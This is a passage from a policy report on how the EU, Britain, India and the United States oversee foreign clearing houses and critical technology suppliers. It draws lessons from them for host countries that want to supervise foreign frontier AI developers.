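| Pension funds | almost none | – |

The figure for clearing members also includes the savings from offsetting ordinary swaps against inflation contracts, which they would lose. Firms that mostly use EU currencies could have moved cheaply, and most of the cost would have fallen on the large banks and funds that also trade in dollars. EU clearing members told ESMA that, without access to London, EU dealers might have to give up much of their market-making. Dealers from outside the EU with access to both pools would have linked the two, charging EU customers for the service, and might have withdrawn in a crisis, when those customers needed them most.

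ESMA also could not be sure that clearing would move to the EU. EU banks might have moved their trades to clearing houses in the United States, where ESMA's cooperation agreement covered only Tier 1 supervision. The EU would then have borne all the costs of the move and known less about the clearing houses its banks used than it had when they were in London. Banks could also have set up subsidiaries outside the EU to keep using LCH, though they would have faced higher capital requirements.

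ESMA concluded that the costs of refusal outweighed the benefits "at this point in time". It proposed instead that the EU give its firms incentives to reduce their exposure to London and that ESMA get more say in a crisis, including the right to approve a Tier 2 clearing house's recovery plan.

### Active accounts

The 2024 reform, known as EMIR 3, made the first proposal law. It puts the duty on EU firms, which EU authorities can fine, and requires nothing of LCH. The rule covers interest-rate contracts in euros and zloty, and short-term interest-rate contracts in euros. It leaves out credit default swaps because ICE had stopped clearing them in London in 2023.

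The rule applies to an EU firm if it is already legally required to use clearing houses and its positions in these contracts exceed the €3 billion clearing threshold. The firm then has six months to open an account at an EU clearing house. The account must work at all times and be able to take in a large flow of trades from London at short notice, and the firm must test this at least once a year. To stop groups avoiding the rule by moving business abroad, a firm in an EU-based group must count trades that the group's foreign subsidiaries clear.

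Firms with more than €6 billion outstanding must also use the account. According to Article 7a, as published on ESMA's website, they must clear an annual average of at least five trades per reference period in each of the most relevant subcategories of each class of contract. A subcategory combines a range of sizes with a range of maturities, so a firm cannot comply by clearing only a few small trades. Each class can have at most five subcategories. The reference period is at least six months for firms with less than €100 billion outstanding and at least one month for larger ones. At the strictest setting the law allows, firms below €100 billion would have to clear 50 trades a year in each class, and larger firms 300.

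Those numbers are small for a big dealer, and the rule sets no minimum share of a firm's business. Firms that already clear 85 per cent of these contracts in the Union are exempt from most of the operational duties, and a firm with few trades may need to clear only one per subcategory. *EMIR 3*, a guide by the law firm McDermott, says that criticism of the original proposal led to a significantly weaker final rule. Firms that ignore the rule can still face penalties of up to 3 per cent of average daily turnover for each day of delay.

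By February 2026, about 500 firms had reported that they were covered. They made up only a quarter of the EU firms active in these contracts but held more than 90 per cent of the total value. According to ESMA's *First Annual Report of the Joint Monitoring Mechanism* (2026), at the end of 2024 EU clearing houses held only about 20 per cent of ordinary euro interest-rate swaps, 6 per cent of overnight swaps and 3 per cent of futures on Euribor, the main euro interbank rate.

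Some business has moved since then. Smaller firms shifted the most, and a few left London, while the largest banks changed little. The share of EU clearing members' collateral held at the London clearing houses fell from 58 per cent at the end of 2024 to 51 per cent a year later. But ESMA attributes the fall to members posting more collateral in the Union. The amount in London did not drop, so by that measure EU banks had as much exposure there as before. Eurex's share of euro swaps reached 13.2 per cent in the first quarter of 2026, up 2.6 percentage points in a year, according to Clarus, which attributes the rise partly to the new rule.

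More than 80 per cent of the new euro swap accounts opened by investment firms and other end users had not been used, according to the Risk.net article *Many Eurex accounts remain inactive as reporting deadline looms*. Firms told ESMA that collateral costs, liquidity and the range of products still decided where they cleared. Some also have to value their swaps using prices from the London clearing houses, so clearing elsewhere would create a mismatch. ESMA will give its full assessment in 2027, when it has better data.

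The European Systemic Risk Board distinguishes three dangers in a foreign clearing house. Its failure could cause huge losses ("too big to fail"), its customers may have no alternative ("lock-in power"), and it or its home authorities can change the rules to foreigners' disadvantage ("rulebook power"). The Board expects active accounts to reduce lock-in, since a working alternative will exist. It expects them to do less to limit possible losses, because the exposures can stay in London, and to affect rulebook power only indirectly, if at all.

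On that view, an empty account still has some value if the firm can use it on the day London becomes unavailable. The annual test matters more than the five trades, though the trades show that the connection works. But thousands of firms may try to move at once to a clearing house with too few dealers to trade with.

ISDA, the derivatives industry's trade association, argues that the EU's existing supervisory powers already deal with the risks of clearing in London. This argument is persuasive for ordinary times, when ESMA can demand documents and inspect, but weaker for a crisis, because the Bank of England would make the decisions and the EU would have only a non-binding promise of consultation.

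### What an AI location rule would have to move

A location rule for AI modelled on the 2011 policy would require a frontier developer to incorporate in the host country and control its core functions from there, including training models, testing them for dangerous abilities and deciding when to release them. No American or Chinese company is likely to move all these functions for one foreign market. A realistic rule would cover some of the following: staff, model weights, the servers that run the model, and records.

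Staff are the hardest to move and probably the most useful to a regulator. The engineers who trained a model know where it was poorly tested, and the executives above them can order its withdrawal. A small local office can receive legal papers and pass on questions, but its staff know only what headquarters tells them. For the office to be useful, the rule would have to specify which decisions its staff can make on their own, such as suspending the service in that country.

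Model weights are easier to move than euro clearing, because the developer can copy them and keep the original. A clearing house is valuable because everyone's trades are in one place, so moving some of them makes both pools worse. A model in a Frankfurt data centre works just as well for a German user whether or not Americans use another copy in Virginia. Local hosting still has drawbacks, since specialised machines may stand idle in a small market, new versions may arrive later, and each extra copy gives thieves another target. A developer that considers its weights dangerous or commercially valuable may refuse to place them in a country whose security it doesn't trust.

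Once the servers are in the country, its authorities can enter the building, copy the usage logs and order the operator to switch the model off. They can also test the exact version that people are using, whereas a developer running the model from abroad can change it overnight without telling the authorities.

Records would be the easiest thing to keep in the host country. A host could require a developer to deposit its safety test results, incident reports and a description of the training data with a local custodian before it offers a model. The EU obtains documents from LCH without a deposit, because the firm consented to provide them in order to get recognition, and it can ask for whatever it needs, including documents that a deposit might have left out. With a deposit, the host already holds the papers if the company stops cooperating, but the developer chooses what to hand over unless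 the host can check the deposit against the originals.

### Hosting a foreign model in Europe

Several companies already offer "sovereign" hosting, in which an operator in the customer's country runs a foreign model under local law. In September 2025, the German software company SAP and OpenAI announced such a service for Germany's public sector. SAP's German subsidiary Delos Cloud was to run OpenAI's models in German data centres using Microsoft's cloud technology, so the models and much of the software beneath them would still be American.

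Such an arrangement gives a German regulator a company it can fine, inspect and question. Officials' requests to the model stay on German servers, and the service can keep running if a cable or a company's overseas data centre fails. Under the CLOUD Act, an American law of 2018, American authorities can order a company within their jurisdiction to hand over data it controls, wherever it is stored. A data centre in Frankfurt therefore protects confidentiality less if it belongs to an American cloud company than if its operator is subject only to German law.

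The regulator learns little about the model because the operator did not train it. Any fault in the developer's weights is also in the German copy. The developer still writes the terms of use, decides what the next version will do and can end the contract, perhaps on its government's orders. If the contract lets the operator keep the weights, it could keep running the old version for a time, but without fixes. The arrangement does not cover people who use the developer's own app.

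Local hosting does little about the Board's three dangers. It reduces lock-in slightly, because it gives the host some protection against a sudden interruption. It does not protect against a fault that strikes every copy at once, and the developer keeps nearly all its power over the rulebook.

A rule like the active account would do more to reduce lock-in. The host country could require hospitals, banks and ministries that depend on one model to keep a second one, from a different developer, connected and approved for the same work. They would send it some real tasks every month and rehearse a full switch once a year. The host could enforce this entirely against organisations on its own soil. Experience with clearing suggests that many would do the minimum, so the rehearsal would need an outside check, with the results going to the regulator. If the worry is a government's orders, the second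 developer should also have a different home country, since two Californian developers could receive the same order on the same day.

Neither rule would give the host access to what the developer knows about its own model. For that, the host needs the developer's consent, as the EU obtained from LCH, or help from a supervisor in the developer's home country.

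## Agreements between supervisors: the Indian and American cases

A home supervisor decides how much help to give a foreign one. The two usually set out what they expect of each other in a memorandum of understanding. ESMA needs one with the supervisor of every foreign clearing house it recognises. For several years it had none with India that satisfied EU law, so large European banks risked losing their direct access to Indian clearing houses. The EU's long dispute with the United States over clearing ended on different terms.

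### What two supervisors promise each other

The Bank of England's *Memorandum of Understanding* with ESMA, which took effect on 14 March 2025, covers the three recognised London clearing houses. It replaced a September 2020 agreement because EMIR 3 had changed what such documents must contain.

Most of the agreement is about sharing information. ESMA can ask the Bank in writing for anything it cannot get elsewhere, stating what it wants, why, when it needs it and who else will see it. The Bank also agrees to report some things without being asked, such as a clearing house's plans to add or drop services. Officials from both sides meet at least every six months.

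Each authority is also to warn the other of any event that could destabilise a clearing house, including a breach of its licence, and of sanctions with a material effect. But the authority that holds the information decides what counts as "material", so if the Bank judged a problem too small to mention, ESMA might never learn of it.

The terms on inspections vary by tier and are much milder than ESMA's formal powers. ESMA will not inspect Tier 1 clearing houses, though the Bank may invite it to join a review. For Tier 2 houses, ESMA tries to join visits the Bank has already planned and sends its own inspectors separately only in limited cases. It tells the Bank first, even when the clearing house gets no notice, and Bank officials may come along.

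In an emergency, the Bank leads and consults ESMA "to the extent possible". If the two disagree about how to supervise a clearing house and their senior officials cannot settle it, the Bank decides, though ESMA may still act under its own law.

Confidentiality makes the rest possible, because supervisors' files contain many commercial secrets that they could not otherwise share. ESMA may use what the Bank gives it only to check compliance with EU rules. ESMA normally gives the Bank five working days' notice before passing anything to another EU authority on the agreed list, and generally needs the Bank's consent to show it to anyone else. None of these limits applies to documents that ESMA obtains directly from a clearing house, so a host has good reason to want its own power to demand them.

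Like most agreements between supervisors, this one creates no legal obligations, and either side can refuse to cooperate on grounds of public interest. Supervisors generally have no power to make treaties, and they cannot promise away duties that their legislatures have given them. An informal text is also quicker to revise. Under this agreement, clearing houses have no right to challenge a request for assistance. Either authority can leave on 90 days' notice, but ESMA would then consider withdrawing recognition if no equivalent agreement followed in reasonable time, which gives the Bank a reason to keep its promises.

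Where many countries depend on one firm, their supervisors also share information about it in standing groups called colleges. ESMA runs one for foreign clearing houses. Its members include the central banks concerned and the supervisors of the EU's own clearing houses, clearing members and trading venues. Under EMIR as adopted in 2012, the college for a new clearing house inside the EU could block its authorisation if all members other than the home supervisor jointly opposed it. The college for foreign clearing houses has no such veto, and it relies on the information the home supervisor is willing to send.

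### India refuses

Before the 2019 reform, Indian and European regulators cooperated without much trouble. The Commission found India's rules equivalent in December 2016. ESMA then signed agreements with the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the central bank, and the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), the markets regulator. The agreement with SEBI provided for the exchange of information about clearing houses that had applied for EU recognition (ESMA, 2017).

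The reform required ESMA to review its existing recognitions and to conclude new agreements by 22 March 2022. Those agreements now had to include the home authorities' consent to investigations and on-site inspections, although ESMA could inspect only Tier 2 houses. The Indian authorities would not sign. On 31 October 2022 ESMA (2022) announced that it would withdraw recognition from six Indian clearing houses. One, the Clearing Corporation of India, answers to the RBI. Three answer to SEBI, and two to the International Financial Services Centres Authority (IFSCA), which regulates a special financial zone in Gujarat.

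T. Rabi Sankar, a deputy governor of the RBI, gave the fullest public account of the objection in November 2024. Rediff's *RBI DG* quotes him calling ESMA's wish to audit the Clearing Corporation "extra jurisdictional" and saying that no country could agree to it without compromising its sovereignty. He compared the EU to a parent who wants to inspect a neighbour's house regularly because their child plays there. An RBI report had earlier warned that if every country made such rules, they would create "a parallel maze of laws", according to Northeast Herald's *RBI working on alternate solutions for Indian banks hit by ESMA regulations*.

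Sankar's comparison is fair up to a point. European banks share in the losses if a clearing house fails, so the EU had a real interest in how the Indian clearing houses managed their risks. But EU law let ESMA stop European banks from using clearing houses it distrusted, and the trouble began when European authorities had to use that power.

### The grace periods and the bill

ESMA delayed the effect of its decision by six months, to 30 April 2023. In February 2023 the French and German regulators announced that, for the time being, they would not prioritise action against their banks for staying in the Indian clearing houses. ESMA's *Decision of AMF/ACPR and BaFin regarding actions relating to their domestic participants* (2023) acknowledges the "significant impact" on some firms and takes note of the two countries' plans. BaFin's *ESMA decides to refuse the recognition of six central counterparties*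 (2023) gives 31 October 2024 as the German deadline for compliance. The banks thus gained two years from ESMA's decision, the last 18 months only because their own supervisors chose not to enforce the law.

The banks had no good options. *EU banks ‘will play for time’ in stand-off over India’s CCPs*, a Risk.net article, reports that lawyers expected them to wait for a change in EU law instead of setting up Indian subsidiaries. A subsidiary, as an Indian company, could join an Indian clearing house itself, but it would need its own capital, whereas a branch relies on its parent's. Leaving was hardly practical for a bank that wanted to trade Indian government bonds, since according to Rediff they all go through the Clearing Corporation.

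Waiting also cost money, because EU capital rules treat exposures to a recognised clearing house as very safe and demand much more capital for exposures to an unrecognised one. According to *Indian CCPs derecognition costs BNPP Deutsche €6bn in RWAs*, also from Risk.net, the dispute added €5.9 billion in one quarter to the risk-weighted assets of BNP Paribas and Deutsche Bank. Risk-weighted assets are a bank's assets adjusted for risk, and they determine how much capital it must hold. At a capital ratio of 12 per cent, for example, the two banks together would have needed about €700 million more capital. BNP Paribas's risk-weighted exposure to clearing houses rose by 90 per cent that quarter.

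### Britain settles first

The Bank of England had also warned that it might stop recognising the Clearing Corporation from July 2023. In December 2023 it signed an agreement with the RBI under which it relies on the RBI's supervision. In November 2024, after the European deadline, Sankar said that ESMA might reach a similar deal but that the EU would have to change its law first, according to Informist's *In talks with ESMA about CCIL, may strike deal similar to BoE* (2024). British law had given the Bank enough discretion to make its agreement, whereas ESMA had to insist on everything on the EU's list.

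Risk.net's *EU takes steps to avoid India clearing house lockout* reported that proposed amendments to EMIR might bring a settlement closer, and that other Asian regulators might share India's concerns. The amended law, EMIR 3, took effect at the end of 2024 with a revised list of contents for cooperation agreements.

The RBI and ESMA signed their agreement on 27 January 2026. Rediff's *RBI-Esma MoU set to end CCIL impasse* (2026) describes it as part of the trade pact that India and the EU concluded that day after almost two decades of negotiation, so the supervisors probably had help from politicians who wanted the matter closed. ESMA (2026) then recognised the Clearing Corporation as a Tier 1 clearing house from 30 June. SEBI signed its own agreement on 4 September, which allowed the clearing houses it supervises to apply again, and ESMA (2026) reported that talks with IFSCA were continuing.

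ESMA's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2026) with SEBI contains no right of inspection. Every European request for information or cooperation goes through SEBI, which can refuse on grounds of national interest. ESMA owes SEBI the same cooperation in return. The agreement covers only Tier 1 clearing houses, so if ESMA moved one to Tier 2, the two regulators would have to negotiate again over the powers that India rejected. Either regulator can leave the agreement on 30 days' notice, but if no equivalent agreement replaces it within a reasonable time, ESMA will withdraw its recognition of the clearing houses.

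Lai (2026) reported in November, in *EU banks in India cut contingency costs after clearing deal*, that the agreements had lifted the threat to direct clearing by BNP Paribas, Société Générale and Deutsche Bank. The underlying dispute over foreign oversight is still unresolved. According to a March 2026 report on Regulation Asia's *European Securities and Markets Authority* page, the January agreement depends on the EU addressing India's objections to it in its next review of EMIR. Britain has extended its approach. In October, SEBI and the Bank of England signed an agreement that lets the Bank rely on SEBI's supervision, according to The Indian Awaaz's *SEBI and Bank of England sign MoU to strengthen regulatory cooperation* (2026).

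### The United States as host and home

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures and most swaps, deals with foreign clearing houses directly. A clearing house that wants to clear swaps for American customers has to register with the CFTC, even if it is based abroad. A fully registered house follows the CFTC's rules, opens its records to the agency and accepts its examiners. LCH registered in 2001, so it had answered to a foreign regulator for almost two decades when ESMA acquired similar powers over it.

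The EU and the United States came into conflict when the EU also became a host supervisor and American clearing houses needed its recognition. Talks on whether American rules were equivalent to the EU's took more than three years, mainly because the two sides calculated collateral for futures differently.

American clearing houses set collateral on the assumption that closing out a failed member's positions would take one day, while European houses assumed two. If each day's price movement is independent of the last, the risk over two days is about 1.4 times (the square root of two) the risk over one. But American houses collected collateral for each customer separately, whereas European houses could offset the positions of customers who shared an account.

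Suppose a contract needs $1,000 of collateral for one day, and therefore about $1,414 for two. A broker's customers hold 100 contracts that gain if the price rises and 80 that gain if it falls. The American method requires $1,000 for each of the 180 contracts, or $180,000. The European method requires $1,414 for each of the 20 contracts by which the two sides differ, or about $28,000. For 20 contracts that the broker holds for itself, the American method requires $20,000 and the European method about $28,000. American rules were therefore stricter for customers and looser for brokers' own trades.

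On 10 February 2016 Jonathan Hill, the EU's commissioner for financial services, and Timothy Massad, the CFTC's chairman, announced a common approach that reflected this difference. In March the Commission found American rules equivalent, on condition that a clearing house seeking recognition applied the two-day standard to its members' own positions in exchange-traded contracts. The clearing house also had to hold enough resources to survive the failure of its two largest members and limit sudden increases in collateral during a crisis. These conditions applied to the clearing houses' own rulebooks, so the CFTC did not have to change its regulations. Contracts on American farm products were exempt.

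The CFTC let EU clearing houses registered in the United States meet many of its requirements by following EMIR. The EU also amended its own rules so that European houses could use the one-day method if they collected collateral for each customer separately. During the talks, the Commission had repeatedly postponed the higher capital charges that EU banks would otherwise have faced for using American houses, so those banks avoided the kind of costs that BNP Paribas and Deutsche Bank later incurred over India.

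The United States objected when the EU proposed to supervise foreign clearing houses directly. In 2018 Christopher Giancarlo, then the CFTC's chairman, warned that his agency might restrict European firms' access to American markets in response. ESMA later placed the American clearing houses in Tier 1.

### The CFTC's 20 per cent test

In 2020 the CFTC adopted rules that leave more of the work to home supervisors, unless a foreign house poses "substantial risk to the U.S. financial system". A house does so if it meets both of these conditions:

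- it holds at least 20 per cent of the initial margin (the basic collateral) that American clearing members must post for swaps at all the houses that the CFTC has registered or exempted;
- American clearing members account for at least 20 per cent of the initial margin that the house itself requires for swaps.

The count of American members includes foreign subsidiaries of American groups. If a clearing house is close to 20 per cent on either measure, the CFTC can use its judgement. Clearing houses below the threshold have two alternatives to full registration.

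| Status | Which houses | Rules they follow | Whose swaps they can clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full registration | Any, and the only option for those that pose substantial risk | The CFTC's | American banks and their customers |
| Registration with alternative compliance | No substantial risk, and home rules that meet the CFTC's core principles | Mostly home rules, plus the CFTC's protections for customers' collateral | American banks and their customers |
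| Exemption | No substantial risk, and comparable, comprehensive supervision at home | Home rules | American banks for their own account |

Both alternatives require a cooperation agreement between the CFTC and the home supervisor. LCH, which dominates dollar swap clearing, was the foreign clearing house most likely to fall within the test.

The second condition makes the CFTC's claim narrower than the EU's. Suppose American members post $200 billion of initial margin for swaps worldwide, with $50 billion of it at one foreign house. That 25 per cent share meets the first condition. But if the house collects $400 billion from all its members, Americans account for only 12.5 per cent of its margin, so it fails the second condition and the CFTC would leave it to its home supervisor. The EU's thresholds for Tier 2 are fixed sums in euros, so a house can qualify even if Europeans are a small part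 of its business. The American approach causes less friction with other governments, but it could leave the CFTC with only light powers over a house holding $50 billion of American members' collateral.

### Why Britain accepted inspectors and India did not

LCH signed its consent form because it depends on foreign customers for its income, and Britain wanted to keep that business in London. British officials were also used to the CFTC and claim similar powers over foreign clearing houses that matter to Britain.

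The Clearing Corporation of India mainly serves India's own market. European banks joined it to trade there, and most of its business would have continued if they had left. ESMA's sanction therefore hurt the EU's banks more than it hurt India. The EU's national regulators softened the sanction, its legislators rewrote the rule, and after almost four years ESMA had an agreement to exchange information through the home supervisor, much like the arrangement it had in 2017. India took some risk with foreign investors, but it conceded no right of inspection.

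Size mattered in the American case because each side's banks needed the other's clearing houses and each regulator could retaliate. The regulators therefore agreed to defer to each other, with extra conditions for the firms.

A frontier AI developer could resemble either LCH or the Clearing Corporation. If it has many paying customers in the host country, it has LCH's reasons to sign a consent form. Its home government may still object, as India did, and the host country's own firms would suffer if the service stopped. An agreement between supervisors works only if the home authority has information to share. SEBI can answer ESMA's questions because Indian law gives it the right to collect the information. An AI safety institute whose access to a developer's models depends on a voluntary agreement with the company can share only what the company allows.

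## Technology suppliers to banks: direct oversight in the EU and Britain

A cloud company such as Amazon Web Services needs no financial licence at home, so foreign regulators cannot rely on a home supervisor in the way ESMA does for the clearing house LCH. Yet a fault in the company's data centres can stop payments at many banks at once. American federal law does not require AI developers to hold a licence either, so technology suppliers are a closer precedent for them than clearing houses are.

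The EU and Britain decided to oversee the most important suppliers directly. Regulators call these suppliers critical third parties, because so many financial firms depend on them that the failure of one would be a problem for the whole financial system.

### How the EU chooses its critical suppliers

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers and report it to their regulators. *UK regulatory consultation hopes to bridge gaps in AI adoption*, an article in the trade publication WatersTechnology, describes this as taking stock of the EU's dependence on technology companies, especially American ones.

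Three EU authorities use the registers to decide which suppliers are critical: ESMA for markets, the European Banking Authority for banks, and the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority for insurers and pension funds. They consider how badly a large failure at the supplier would disrupt financial services, whether its customers include the most important banks, how much those customers rely on it for critical functions, and how hard it would be to replace. A supplier has six weeks to respond to a proposed designation, but the authorities can designate it without its agreement. A clearing house, by contrast, comes under ESMA's supervision only if it applies for recognition.

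Each critical supplier then gets a lead overseer from among the three authorities, based on which sector's customers hold the most assets, so a company that mainly serves banks would normally answer to the European Banking Authority. The lead overseer examines the supplier's security, backup systems, governance and use of subcontractors, and recommends changes.

The authorities published their first list on 18 November 2025. It has 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, as well as Oracle, IBM, SAP, Bloomberg, Accenture and Tata Consultancy Services. Google also develops frontier models, but it is on the list through its cloud subsidiary. OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list.

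### Foreign suppliers under DORA

A financial firm may use a critical supplier from outside the EU only if the supplier sets up an EU subsidiary within twelve months of being designated as critical. The restriction applies to the financial firm, which EU regulators can punish. For the first 19 companies designated, the deadline was November 2026. Several are based outside the EU, including IBM and Bloomberg in the United States and Tata in India, but companies of that size generally had European subsidiaries already, so they probably had to do little to comply.

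DORA's subsidiary requirement gives the lead overseer a company inside the Union to question. It is much lighter than the European Central Bank's 2011 location policy, which would have made a clearing house move its management and core functions to the euro area. Under DORA, a supplier can keep serving European banks from data centres abroad and store their data there.

The lead overseer has to work through the subsidiary and the supplier's premises in the Union first. If that isn't enough, it can inspect premises elsewhere that the supplier uses to serve EU financial firms, but only if all of these conditions hold:

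- the overseer considers the inspection necessary for its duties;
- the inspection directly concerns services to financial firms in the Union;
- the supplier consents;
- the overseer has officially notified the authorities of the country concerned, and they have not objected.

LCH had to give unconditional consent in advance and would lose its European customers if it withdrew that consent. A technology supplier can decide whether to consent to each inspection. Its home government can also veto an inspection, which would have met India's objection to foreign inspectors. If either refuses, the overseer has to rely on the documents it already has, and its recommendations must take account of what it could not check.

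### Penalties and the last resort

The lead overseer can impose a daily penalty on a supplier that withholds information, obstructs an investigation or fails to report on how it has fixed problems. The supplier first gets at least 30 days to comply. The penalty can then reach 1 per cent of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for up to six months. A supplier with an annual turnover of €50 billion would owe up to about €1.4 million a day, or roughly €250 million over six months. That is half a per cent of a year's turnover, and a company with something serious to hide might choose to pay it.

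These charges do not apply to a supplier that cooperates with the inquiry but ignores the recommendations. The supplier has 60 days to say that it will follow them or explain why it won't. If it does not answer, or its explanation is inadequate, the overseer can make that public. National regulators inform the affected banks of the risks, and the banks must take those risks into account when managing their dealings with the supplier.

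If a bank does too little, its national regulator can, as a last resort, order it to suspend its use of the service until the supplier has dealt with the risks. The regulator can also order the bank to end the contract. Both orders go to the bank, so the supplier may never receive one. Before issuing an order, the regulator has to consider how serious the risk is and whether suspension would endanger the bank's operations.

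### The British regime

Britain added its regime to the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* in 2023. The Treasury decides which suppliers are critical, and may choose a company only if a failure or disruption in its services "could threaten the stability of, or confidence in, the UK financial system". It must consider how much essential activities depend on those services, and how many and what types of financial firms use them. It must also consult the regulators and let the company respond. According to Linklaters' *UK lays out six-month process to choose critical third parties*, the process usually begins with a recommendation from a regulator.

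Three regulators share the oversight: the Bank of England; the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank that supervises banks and insurers; and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which polices how financial firms treat customers and markets. Their joint rules, set out in the Bank of England's *PS16/24* (2024), aim to manage the risk that a supplier's failure poses to financial stability. A critical supplier must map the people, technology and other suppliers behind its important services, test whether those services could continue through a severe disruption, report serious incidents to the regulators and affected customers, and assess its own compliance every year. The PRA Rulebook's *Critical Third Parties* also requires the supplier to rehearse its plan for handling an incident, based on "severe but plausible scenarios".

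A regulator can also order a supplier to do, or stop doing, anything that would advance the regulator's objectives, and the order can take effect at once if necessary. A supplier that obeys an order meant to reduce a threat to the financial system cannot be liable for damages for doing so. A cloud company could therefore shut down a compromised service under such an order without fear that its other customers would sue for the interruption. The supplier can challenge an order before a tribunal.

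British regulators can demand documents from the supplier and from other companies in its group, including its parent. They can appoint an expert to report on the supplier, open an investigation and ask a judge for a warrant to enter premises, but the warrant is valid only in Britain. The chapter on critical third parties does not require a foreign supplier to open a British subsidiary, so in some cases everything the regulators want to see will be outside Britain.

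### Nine companies, five of them foreign

The regime came into force on 1 January 2025, but the Treasury took 18 months to name anyone. During that time, the House of Commons Treasury Committee complained about the delay and urged the government to designate AI and cloud providers, according to CMS's *Insights on Commercial*. The first four companies, all cloud providers, came under oversight on 13 July 2026. *UK names Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle 'critical'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they were chosen because the Treasury found that more than 65 per cent of British organisations rely on these four for their infrastructure. The Treasury added five more companies on 17 November, according to *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026).

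| Company named | Established in | Group's home | Named in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Ireland Operations Limited | Ireland | United States | July 2026 |
| Google Cloud EMEA Limited | Ireland | United States | July 2026 |
| Amazon Web Services EMEA SARL | Luxembourg | United States | July 2026 |
| Oracle Corporation UK Limited | Britain | United States | July 2026 |
| BlackRock Financial Management, Inc. | United States | United States | November 2026 |
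| Bloomberg L.P. | United States | United States | November 2026 |
| Bottomline Technologies Limited | Britain | United States | November 2026 |
| Broadridge Financial Solutions Limited | Britain | United States | November 2026 |
| Form3 UK Limited | Britain | Britain | November 2026 |

Eight of the nine named companies belong to American groups, but only two are themselves American. The Treasury seems to have picked whichever company serves British customers, wherever it is based. Where it named an Irish subsidiary, regulators can still legally demand documents from the American parent, because that power covers the whole group. In practice, if the parent refused, a British court could not directly compel it, and the regulators would have to put pressure on the subsidiary or its customers.

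The Irish and Luxembourg companies are also on the EU's list, and the EU treats them as local firms. Its overseers can therefore visit offices in Dublin that British regulators can enter only by invitation. CMS reports that the British regulators have signed a memorandum of understanding with the three EU authorities on sharing information about critical suppliers. Bloomberg's European director, Constantin Cotzias, told Wraight's newspaper that "a coherent global approach will be key". Companies on both lists have an interest in not having to answer the same questions twice.

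Britain's regulators began overseeing the first four companies in July but have not yet settled who will pay for it, and in November they asked for views on how to recover the cost. Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026) reports that they want income figures from the designated companies and from others that think they may be designated next. The EU already charges its critical suppliers for their oversight, just as ESMA charges foreign clearing houses.

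### Pressure through the customers

Under this regime, British regulators can publish a criticism of a critical supplier or issue a notice that limits its business with financial firms, but they cannot fine it. A notice can stop the supplier from taking on new financial customers, stop existing customers from using it, or attach conditions to the service. A bank that ignores the notice breaks British financial law and risks punishment by the regulator that licenses it.

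A notice to customers avoids the problem of unpaid fines. It can also cost a supplier far more than a fine, because under a full ban the supplier would lose every British bank, insurer and exchange as a customer at once, and would have to explain why to customers elsewhere.

However, punishing a supplier can also hurt the banks that use it. AFME, the trade association for Europe's wholesale banks, said in its comments on the FCA's disciplinary policy that when a supplier breaks the rules, its customers have to carry out the punishment. Some of them may have no alternative supplier and no staff able to take over the work. AFME wanted the regulators, before choosing a sanction, to consider explicitly how easily customers could replace the supplier.

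British law already limits the power for this reason. A regulator may issue a notice only if satisfied that this will not threaten the stability of the financial system, but the Treasury can designate a company only if disruption to its services could threaten that stability. A sudden, complete ban on Amazon's cloud service would therefore almost certainly be unlawful. A regulator could instead ban new contracts, ban the service's use for payments, or require a gradual move away from it over two or three years. The EU had the same problem with LCH, whose recognition it could legally withdraw, but it was unwilling to accept the consequences.

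Fines suit small offences better than stopping banks from using a supplier. If a supplier fails to submit a report, the regulator needs a penalty it can impose and lift within days, without making banks rebuild their systems. The EU can charge a daily penalty and collect it from the EU subsidiary that the supplier must have. Britain has to rely on publicity and on the supplier's wish to stay on good terms with a regulator that could impose harsher sanctions.

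That wish may be enough for ordinary purposes. The UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* reproduces public statements in which all four cloud companies promise to cooperate. The suppliers' customers also partly support the regulators. When the regulators consulted on the rules, the suppliers wanted to limit the cost of compliance, while the financial firms wanted more accountability and information from the suppliers. A bank negotiating alone with Microsoft gets a standard contract, so it benefits from a regulator that can ask for more. But British oversight is less than five months old, and no company has yet had to choose between obeying an unwelcome order and losing its business in London.

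### Could an AI developer be next?

British law would allow the Treasury to designate a foreign AI developer for direct oversight, because it can designate any "person who provides services" to financial firms. The test is how much damage a disruption would do. In the EU, DORA covers digital and data services that a supplier provides continuously through computer systems, which fits an AI model that a bank uses over the internet. It is unclear whether enough important work depends on a single developer to justify designation.

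The best evidence comes from a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (Bank of England, 2026). *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reported in November that outside suppliers provided 53 per cent of the AI systems that firms rated most important, up from 35 per cent in 2024. The number of systems with that rating grew over those two years, although their share of all reported systems fell from 16 per cent to about 7 per cent. If the two surveys covered similar firms, the number of these systems provided by outside suppliers must have risen by at least half.

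The firms also know less about these systems. Only 24 per cent of respondents said they had deep knowledge of AI from outside suppliers, compared with 77 per cent for their own, and 81 per cent relied on the supplier's assurances and contracts. Forty per cent rate dependence on critical suppliers as a high or severe concern, and respondents expect that share to reach 63 per cent within three years.

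The survey defines third-party AI broadly, however. A fraud detector from a small software company counts as much as a frontier model, and the 53 per cent figure does not measure how many systems would fail if one developer's service went down. Some banks could also switch models more easily than cloud providers, at least for simple tasks. The case for designating either developer weakens as more banks keep a tested second model ready.

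Official advisers have nevertheless moved towards designation. On 14 July 2026 the Treasury published a plan by its two AI Champions for financial services, Harriet Rees of Starling Bank and Rohit Dhawan of Lloyds Banking Group. The plan recommended speeding up the regime and assessing key AI and cloud providers, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *HMT publishes Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* (2026). CFi.CN's *英国银行拿不到顶级AI安全模型 政府顾问紧急敲响警钟* (2026), a Chinese report on the advice, links it to large British banks' difficulty getting access to Anthropic's restricted model Mythos. It also describes a proposal to consider bringing important AI suppliers under financial regulation.

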